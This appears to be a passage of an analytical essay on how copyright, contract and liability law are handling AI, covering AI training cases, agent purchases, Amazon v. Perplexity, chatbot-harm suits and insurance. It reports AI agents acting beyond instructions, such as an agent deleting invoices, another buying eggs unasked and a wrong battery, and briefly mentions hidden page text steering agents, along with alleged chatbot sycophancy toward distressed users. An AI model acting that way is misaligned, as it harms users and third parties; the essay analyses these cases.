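Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. ROSS built a rival search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns. To train it, ROSS hired LegalEase, which wrote some 25,000 memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. For those questions, the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw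 had linked to the headnote.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first left most of the case for a jury in 2023. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes. He then let ROSS appeal before the rest of the case was finished, calling the issues "hard".

The Third Circuit agreed with the district court's result. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had advertised its service as a competitor to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. The court thought the training step between copying the headnotes and selling a competing product changed little, and it called the use "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports. On the fourth fair use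 factor, the court found a developing market for licensing headnotes as training text and noted that Thomson Reuters already used them to train its own AI.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright in the wording of an idea when there are very few ways to express it. The objection matters for headnotes because Westlaw's editors generally follow the language of the opinions they summarise. The Third Circuit answered that editors still choose which point to summarise and how much context to include.

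The ruling conflicts less with the California rulings than their opposite results suggest. ROSS copied one company's editorial work to build a product that did the same job as that company's. Anthropic and Meta trained on books to build general-purpose systems that don't substitute for any particular book. ROSS's system also couldn't write anything new, a difference the Third Circuit stressed, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. So the ruling wouldn't count towards the forecasting question above about two appeals courts disagreeing over generative models.

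The licensing part of the opinion could still matter for generative AI. The Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, published a response titled *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). But Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, goes too far by reading the case to mean that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. Market effect is only one of the four fair use factors, and ROSS also lost on the first factor.

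Five months earlier, the Third Circuit had ruled on another case of copying. UpCodes had republished building standards word for word after governments wrote them into law, and the court held that this was probably fair use. It stressed that UpCodes did so to tell people what the law is, and the owner hadn't proved that UpCodes was taking its market, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026). Fair use is hard to predict when results vary this much with the facts, but that was already true before AI.

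### The dispute over market dilution

The two California judges agreed about who should win but disagreed about what counts as harm. Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 books a year. Readers then start buying cheap AI-generated romances that don't copy her text or characters, and her sales fall to 8,000. This is called market dilution, and judges disagree about whether her 2,000 lost sales count as harm under the fourth fair use factor.

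In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge Alsup thought that competing works generated by AI didn't count as market harm under fair use, since copyright doesn't protect authors from competition. He compared the complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria thought that AI-generated works could cause market harm by diluting the market for human-written books, and that this would often make unlicensed training unlawful. Meta won because the authors who sued it had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution.

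Harm is hard to prove under Chhabria's approach. The novelist would need to show both that AI books took her sales and that training on protected books made those AI books better or more numerous. Any one book is a tiny part of the training data, so a model trained without hers would presumably have taken the same 2,000 sales. It makes sense to count the harm only if a court considers all the copied books together. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that individual rights are a poor fit for such a collective and speculative harm.

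A good reply to Sag is that if every copied book is judged alone, a company that copies a million books may cause no measurable harm to any of them, even if together they made a product that takes a large share of the market. The drawback is that a theory of dilution could apply to human authors too. Authors Alliance, which supports OpenAI on this point, warns in a brief that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

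### The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

The dispute over dilution is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen similar cases were combined in his court in April 2025. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use and related questions without a trial. By late November he had not ruled on those questions or certified the proposed class of book authors. Without certification, the authors can't sue on behalf of everyone whose books OpenAI copied.

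Outside groups filed 56 briefs: 29 for the rights holders, 19 for the companies and 8 for neither side. At least 44 of them discuss dilution. *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* (Fischer, 2026) describes the case as a proxy fight over the wider creative economy. The labels on the briefs can mislead, as Sag's brief supports neither party but its main arguments favour the companies.

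The licensing arguments are partly circular, because counting lost licence fees as harm assumes that owners were entitled to them, which is true only if training isn't fair use. The usual response is to ask whether a real market for licences exists. The Copyright Alliance (2026) says in its own brief that robust markets for training licences already exist, while Sag says licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Both could be right, since a newspaper group can sign a contract with OpenAI but millions of people who have posted online can't.

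Sag also argues that licences bought to get access to material, or to avoid a lawsuit, don't prove there is a wider market for training rights. Some of today's licences probably reflect fear of losing in court, so a ruling for the AI companies would reduce the price of the licences that rights holders now cite as evidence of that market.

The Times also says OpenAI's models can reproduce its articles verbatim. A model that does this looks much more like a substitute for the newspaper, and the California rulings protect OpenAI less against that claim.

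### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

The largest payment so far concerns how a company obtained books. On 20 July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved Anthropic's settlement with the authors and publishers whose books it had taken from pirate sites. Silicon Canals reports that the settlement covers 482,460 works, which gives about $3,109 a work:

$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,460 ≈ $3,109

US law lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages instead of proving an actual loss. The court sets an amount for each work, which is ordinarily at least $750 and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

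| Basis | Per work | For all 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum, not wilful | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum, wilful | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the minimum award and 2% of the maximum, but the maximum is a poor guide to what the authors would have won. The judge noted that the $750 minimum is also the most common award, and that a multi-billion-dollar verdict might not survive an appeal, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). If the authors had a 60% chance of winning at trial, they would have needed an average award of about $5,200 a work to match the settlement's expected value. That is well above the usual award but far below the maximum, so the authors gave up a chance of a much larger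 sum in return for certainty.

A claimant's payment depends on the lawyers' fees and how many people claim. The judge awarded the lawyers about $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they requested. By 16 April, rights holders had filed claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. Dividing the remaining $1.4 billion among those works gives about $3,175 each, before administrative costs. An author who splits the payment equally with a publisher would get nearly $1,600. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that participation in class actions is usually below 10%, so this money is reaching an unusually large share of the people it is meant for.

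The settlement covers Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed works up to 25 August 2025, but it doesn't set a price for training. Authors can still sue over the output of Anthropic's models or over anything the company does later. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic had used pirated books to train Claude, but the company told the court that it hadn't trained any commercially released model on any part of the two pirated collections.

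If Anthropic had bought a copy of each listed book for $15, it would have spent about $7.2 million, less than 0.5% of what it is paying in the settlement. Under Alsup's ruling, it could then have lawfully scanned the books and trained on them without paying the authors anything more. The settlement gives companies a strong reason to buy the books they train on, but much less reason to negotiate over training.

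The settlement also means the case produces no appeals court precedent. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal closed the case without the precedent the industry dreads. Alsup's opinion may persuade other judges but doesn't bind them.

### Pressure from volume

Deezer, a French music streaming service, gives the clearest figures on how much AI-generated work people are publishing. In an October 2026 announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, it said it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

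Few people seem to listen to AI-generated tracks on Deezer. The tracks make up 1–3% of the service's streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, for instance because bots played them to collect royalties. If the 85% figure still held, genuine listening to them would be about 0.15–0.45% of all streams. These figures are evidence against large-scale dilution in music so far. However, Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and a service that promoted them might see much more listening.

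Volume puts less pressure on copyright than on courts, since a doctrine can't have a backlog. Under the human-author rule, a track made without meaningful human input has no US copyright at all. Such a track can still cost musicians money, because streaming services commonly pay royalties from a shared pool and fraudulent plays reduce what everyone else receives. That is a problem of fraud and platform rules, not copyright. Volume would matter more to copyright if uploaders routinely claimed to have written generated songs and then used those claims against human musicians.

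### Courts in Britain and Europe

Foreign courts have had to decide whether a trained model itself contains copies of the works it learned from, a question US courts have mostly avoided. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different answers within a week of each other.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered an image generator trained on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. It argued instead that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by offering the model there. The judge rejected this because the model didn't store the photographs.

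GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts. The regional court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model, which made the model a reproduction of them. EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. The court held that this exception covers analysis but not memorised lyrics.

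The contrast may come partly from the evidence. OpenAI's model could recite the lyrics, while the London judge had no comparable reason to think Stability's model contained the photographs. The result still depends on where a case is heard, because a developer that trains a model abroad may be safe in London, but the model may be unlawful in Munich if it has memorised a few songs. Both were trial-level rulings, which higher courts can change. The EU can also make its members' courts agree, because national judges can refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, as a Hungarian court did in 2025 in a publisher's case about Google's chatbot.

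### Whether copyright is breaking or working

The strongest part of the argument that copyright is breaking is how long the cases take. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020 and won its appeal in 2026, after ROSS had closed. The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI had been pending for almost three years when the parties asked Judge Stein to rule on fair use, and OpenAI released several generations of models in the meantime. A court can award damages for copying that happened years earlier, but by then competitors have copied too, and readers and publishers have adjusted to the AI products.

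Copyright cases have been slow before, however. The Authors Guild sued Google in 2005 for scanning library books and lost in the appeals court in 2015, by which time Google had scanned millions of them. Copyright law survived that case, and the opinion is now one of the main authorities in disputes over AI training. This time, more money depends on the outcome, and more companies have acted without waiting for a ruling.

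The conflicting rulings are weaker evidence of breakdown. Most of the differences come from the facts of each case, and an appeals court can resolve the disagreement over dilution in the ordinary way. If Stein rules on fair use, the losing side will almost certainly appeal. The doctrine would be failing only if a split between appeals courts on similar facts lasted for years.

People who think copyright is working can point to the settlement, the licences and the Third Circuit's use of existing rules. Sag similarly says the California rulings "did not announce a new rule". But clear rules can still leave authors with very little. If appeals courts adopt Alsup's approach, a company could buy a second-hand novel, scan it and train a model on it without owing the author anything. Some would call that a failure of copyright, while others would say copyright never entitled authors to payment for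 what readers, or machines, learn from their books.

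## The view that liability and contract fail first

Liability and contract disputes depend on what a person did or agreed to, while copyright disputes are about works and markets. An AI agent can cause damage or buy something without any person having chosen that act, so some lawyers doubt that liability or contract law can handle such cases.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, identifies a difficulty in its title, which is that AI agents create risks but have no intentions. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that incentives, monitoring and other usual ways of controlling human agents may work badly on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. Neither work claims that liability or contract will fail before the courts or copyright do. That ordering is an inference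 from the fact that AI agents already act for people while there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for them, as Judge Milan Smith wrote in the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026).

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to tidy a folder that her firm shares with a client, and the agent deletes a year of the client's invoices. To win a negligence suit, the client must show that someone was careless. But the bookkeeper's instruction was sensible, the company that sold the agent had set it up with ordinary care, and the developer had tested the underlying model. If a human assistant had carelessly deleted the invoices, the firm would have to pay even if it had supervised him well, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. An AI agent isn't an employee, and a tool can't be negligent in law.

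Ayres and Balkin propose a fairly modest repair. Courts would compare an AI agent's conduct with what the law expects of a reasonable person, without asking what the agent intended, and hold the people and companies who use the agent responsible when that conduct falls short. Judges or legislatures could therefore close the gap, and a similar one in contract law was closed more than 25 years ago.

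### Contracts that software makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. According to the drafters' comment, the human intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine", which means that a person who sets a program to buy has agreed in advance to what it buys.

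The statute's drafters assumed that software would stay within its preset programming. But they commented that programs might one day learn from experience and write their own instructions, and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to account for those abilities. The statute therefore probably covers an agent built on a language model.

A harder question is what happens when software makes a deal that no sensible person would make. The leading case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine emptied its list of orders. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for that situation, and the program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed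 the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the traders on the other side had mistakenly believed they were dealing near the market price. In general, a mistake like that undoes a contract only if the other party knew about it, and here the other party had traded through a program. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until it made the trades. He hadn't known that anyone would trade by mistake, so the majority upheld the contracts. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the prices, and such a trader would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

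The majority's test works well for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, as B2C2's did, but much less well for a language-model agent, because no programmer chose the price that the agent offered. Lord Mance's test avoids this problem because it depends on how the deal would look to a person, regardless of the software.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It treats an automated system's actions as those of the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. It also offers states a rule that the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, but it shows that lawmakers can write a workable rule in a few lines.

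Businesses have had little success avoiding liability for what their software does. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claims dispute. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it's hard to find anyone who thinks it was wrong.

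### A shopping agent that buys the wrong battery

A man in Ohio asks a shopping agent to buy a replacement battery for his laptop for under $80. The agent buys a $74 battery that fits a similar model but not his. The sale was final, so the shop refuses a refund.

He almost certainly has a contract with the shop, because he put the agent to work and section 14 lets electronic agents form contracts without a person reviewing them. He could try to rely on another section of the Act, which lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the site gave no chance to correct it. But his own agent made the error here, and it clicked through a confirmation page on the shop's site.

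His bank is unlikely to help. US law limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but a use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. He gave the agent his card details so that it could buy things. The company that makes the agent probably has terms that limit what it owes him, and negligence law seldom compensates people who have lost money but suffered no injury or damage to property. He therefore loses $74. If he lived in the European Union, he could return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

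The result may seem harsh, but the law settles each step without anyone deciding what the agent intended. The outcome is a little less certain if the agent orders 40 batteries for $2,960. The buyer can then undo the sale if the shop had reason to know the order was a mistake. A shop that sells to households should notice something odd, but one that supplies repair businesses might not. If the shop had hidden text on its page instructing agents to choose that battery, the buyer could argue that it had deceived him, though he would first have to find the text.

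A similar case occurred in February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him. Fowler had asked only for a search, so he had a better argument than the man in Ohio. But the grocer saw only an order from Fowler's account using his saved card.

Disputes of this size rarely reach a judge, because shops give refunds to keep their customers and many companies' terms send disputes to private arbitration. The earlier forecasting question about unapproved purchases by agents would resolve "yes" only if a dispute was not settled by a refund or kept in arbitration, went through at least one lower court, and ended in a win for the customer in a state's highest court, all by the end of 2028. The chance of that is probably well below one in ten.

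### Amazon v. Perplexity

The largest dispute over consumer agents so far is between a shop, Amazon, and the maker of an agent, Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks it to buy something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, and objected that the Assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent. Identifying itself would have let Amazon block it.

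Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a trial judge barred the Assistant from customers' accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge thought an agent may break the law by entering an account against the website operator's wishes, even with the customer's permission. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes an earlier description of the order as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to AI agents.

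The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. The Act punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation, and Judge Smith wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The court decided that the customer had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity's own servers had never contacted Amazon's. The Act is mainly a criminal statute, so the court resolved any doubt in Perplexity's favour, and it noted that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

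The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary order, and the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including negligence. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns developers that agents which don't use the customer's computer as a relay carry more risk. This distinction is odd, since an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers could do the same shopping for the same customer, yet the developer might be liable because the agent's requests didn't pass through the customer's computer.

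Amazon can still regulate how customers use its store through its terms of service. The dispute has therefore moved partly from hacking law back to contract, where Amazon would enforce its rules against its own customers. It could close their accounts, but it would lose their business. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), writing for retailers, call the decision an "early and influential guidepost" for companies deciding how to respond to other firms' agents.

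Treating the user as the person who acts works well for purchases, because the user wanted something bought. It works less well when the agent harms someone else, such as the bookkeeper's client. If courts treated the agent only as the user's tool, the loss would fall either on a user who had little control over it or on the victim.

### A chatbot-harm claim, step by step

Most injury claims against AI companies so far concern conversations. The most important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia filed the case in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that the Character.AI app had caused his death. She sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen 2026) summarises the court records in this case and others.

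Garcia had to show that the company owed her son a duty of care. Under Florida law, a company generally owes one when its conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide, except hospitals, jails and others with special responsibility. But a company that markets an app to teenagers for emotional conversations can foresee that some users will be in distress. Judge Anne Conway let the negligence claim proceed in May 2025.

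She would then have needed to prove breach, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. That depends partly on what the company knew about its users. In a separate suit, Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company's records showed more than 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18, about a tenth of the total. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports the figure from a court filing by a group of states. The true number of minors was probably higher, since children often lie about their age online.

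Causation is usually the hardest step. A defendant can argue that the person was already ill, ignored warnings or would have come to harm anyway. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. OpenAI answered that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's advice made him delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. He has to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor and that the doctor would have prevented the embolism.

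Suppose a jury thinks there is a 70% chance that a patient like the plaintiff would have gone to a doctor, and a 65% chance that going would have prevented the harm. Each is more likely than not, but the chance that both are true is only about 46%. Whether the plaintiff wins may depend on whether the jury considers the two questions separately or together. Medical negligence cases have long had this problem, but chatbot cases make it worse, because the chatbot is often one of several influences on a person's decision.

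Under product liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries the product causes even if no one proves the company was careless. Character Technologies argued that its app wasn't a product, and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim. Conway held that the app is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it. She pointed to the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output is speech.

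Her distinction works for a missing age check but is harder to apply to a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever a distressed user tells it. The habit looks like a design defect because it results from how the company trained the model, but it reaches the user only as words. Many of the most serious allegations are of this kind. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one, in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death.

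No court has answered these questions on full evidence. The parties in Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The plaintiffs dropped the case in October, two years after it began, and cannot bring it again. Moen counted three other family suits against the company that ended the same way that month, and found no case where a court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

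The families may have received substantial sums, so the settlements don't mean that the law failed them. But because the terms are secret, other companies have learned little about what courts require of them or what carelessness costs.

### State lawsuits and the Character.AI bankruptcy

State governments have started to bring cases that avoid some of these difficulties. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, the first chatbot-harm case by a state according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October and that private plaintiffs filed five others the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits accusing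 OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

The states rely mainly on consumer protection laws. Under these laws, a state can usually win by showing that a company misled the public or treated it unfairly, without proving what caused a particular person's injury. That removes the hardest step in the families' cases. However, penalties generally go to the state rather than to the families.

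Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, one day after a court-appointed referee approved settlements in a New York family's case. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the filing, in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports a similar explanation from the company's chief executive. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts above $50 million and emphasises the cost of developing its technology, so the lawsuits were at most part of the cause.

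Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder offered just over $32 million for the app, its brand and its models, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The two bids add up to about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. A company's value can fall sharply between the time it takes a risk and the time the claims arrive. The families also had a much richer defendant in Google, which took part in the settlement. People harmed by a start-up with no such partner would share whatever was left in the bankruptcy.

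Bankruptcy also affects what happens to the product. The states had been negotiating safety terms with the company, but the talks failed before it filed. The company had already stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as minors, but the states told the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse this at any time. They asked that any buyer check ages properly, limit minors' chats, and remove characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers. Liability had made the company pay, but it hadn't produced a binding commitment about how the chatbot would behave.

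### The European Union's two directives

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing rules for harm caused by software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into their own laws.

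A person claiming under the directive must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Several rules make this easier for complicated products. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume the defect, the link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. When deciding whether a product is defective, judges can consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, which a chatbot could cause.

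But the directive leaves uncertain whether bad advice counts as a defect. Its preamble treats software as a product, but not information. An Austrian newspaper column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her skin. In 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product under the old directive. A company could argue that its chatbot is more like the column than like a faulty kettle. Conway drew a similar line between an app and the ideas expressed in it, and European courts will have to decide where a chatbot's answers fall.

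The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss, so neither the man with the wrong battery nor a job applicant rejected by a faulty AI screening tool could use it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. A claimant would still have had to prove fault, but a court could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims now depend on each country's ordinary negligence law, under which the applicant may struggle to show why the system rejected her.

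### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Liability law is supposed to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to take care, but this reason weakens when the damage could exceed what the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and there is a 1% chance that its AI system will cause $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is only $100 million, or 1% of the expected harm.

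| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm at a 1% chance | Expected payment by a $10 billion company | Share the company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million | 1% |

This affects how much the company would spend on safety. A $1 billion testing programme that halved the chance of the trillion-dollar accident would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but reduce the company's expected payments by only $50 million. A company that considered only its liability payments would not fund the programme.

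Real companies consider more than that. Their executives may fear prison or disgrace, and most presumably don't want to cause a catastrophe. A larger company also has more to lose, so the problem shrinks when the richest firms do the riskiest work. But these reasons to be careful don't come from liability law, and even a patient court with perfect rules of evidence couldn't make the company in the example pay more than it owns.

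One proposed solution is to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still have money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a small accident that could have been enormous. But the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's loss. For a $1 million accident, that allows about $9 million, while the uncovered risk in the example is $9.9 billion. Weil's proposal would therefore need new legislation to work at that scale, and bills now before Congress would change developers' liability in other ways.

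### What insurers' exclusions show

Another solution is to require companies to carry insurance. An insurer that had promised to pay $100 billion would want to know how a model behaved before its release, and would charge more for a riskier one. This works only if insurers will sell the cover, and many have become less willing to.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, issued optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies starting in January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks. Berkley's wording covered any actual or alleged use of AI, so it could apply to a firm whose staff only used a chatbot to draft letters. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its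 exclusions.

An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $50,000 because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130, so it needs about $6.5 million. If the firms all use the same model and any faulty update affects every firm, the insurer will, on average, pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other. The average yearly cost is $5 million in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second.

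Insurers sometimes exclude a risk because they have too little data to price it, and they may later sell the same cover separately. The AI exclusions therefore don't prove that AI is too dangerous to insure, as is sometimes claimed. Many US insurers excluded data breaches from general policies in 2014, and the market for separate cyber insurance grew. Specialist insurers have already begun to sell cover for AI failures, and firms using AI for ordinary tasks will probably be able to buy it.

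Terrorism is a more worrying comparison. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering it because one event could produce enormous claims, and Congress had to promise federal money in 2002 to bring them back. Catastrophic AI harm looks more like terrorism than like data breaches, because many losses would occur at once and insurers could learn little about them from past claims.

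### Parties and strangers

Contract is likely to hold up much better than liability because the parties can protect themselves before anything goes wrong. A shop can require a person to approve any order above $200, a bank can limit what an agent may spend, and a user can choose an agent that asks first. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user cryptographically sign a record of what the agent may buy. Such records would settle most arguments like Fowler's about the eggs. If agents make too many bad purchases, shops and payment companies lose money and have a reason to change their rules without waiting for a court.

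The danger in contract law is that the terms will be unfair to users. Companies write them and can make users bear the loss from every mistake an AI agent makes. Many people could then lose sums too small to justify a lawsuit, while courts went on enforcing contracts as usual. Contract law would fail these people only if such losses became common and neither consumer law nor competition between agents remedied them.

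Accident victims have no such chance to set terms. The bookkeeper's client never agreed to the use of the agent, and a person injured by an AI system may never have heard of the company that made it. Liability law is under strain but still working for ordinary injuries. It is slow and hasn't yet produced clear rules, but judges have let claims proceed, companies have paid, and Europe has made claims easier to prove.

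Liability law can't fully compensate victims when the harm is larger than any company could pay for, however judges rule on agents and intentions. Nuclear accidents posed the same problem, so governments set up special insurance schemes for nuclear plants. No comparable scheme exists for AI, and there would be no backlog or conflicting rulings to reveal the gap before an accident.

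## Two views that reject the ranking

Two groups of writers would reject a ranking of which legal institutions break first. One expects the law to absorb AI as it absorbed earlier technologies. The other expects AI to weaken every institution that uses it, so that the order of failure hardly matters. Neither group was writing about the ranking, so this is an inference from their broader claims.

### The case for adaptation

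The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best general argument for adaptation. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they argue that AI will also be transformative, but only as fast as people turn new methods into products and then change how they work. A Jotwell review applies this to law. Creating a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades, which would give judges and legislatures time to respond.

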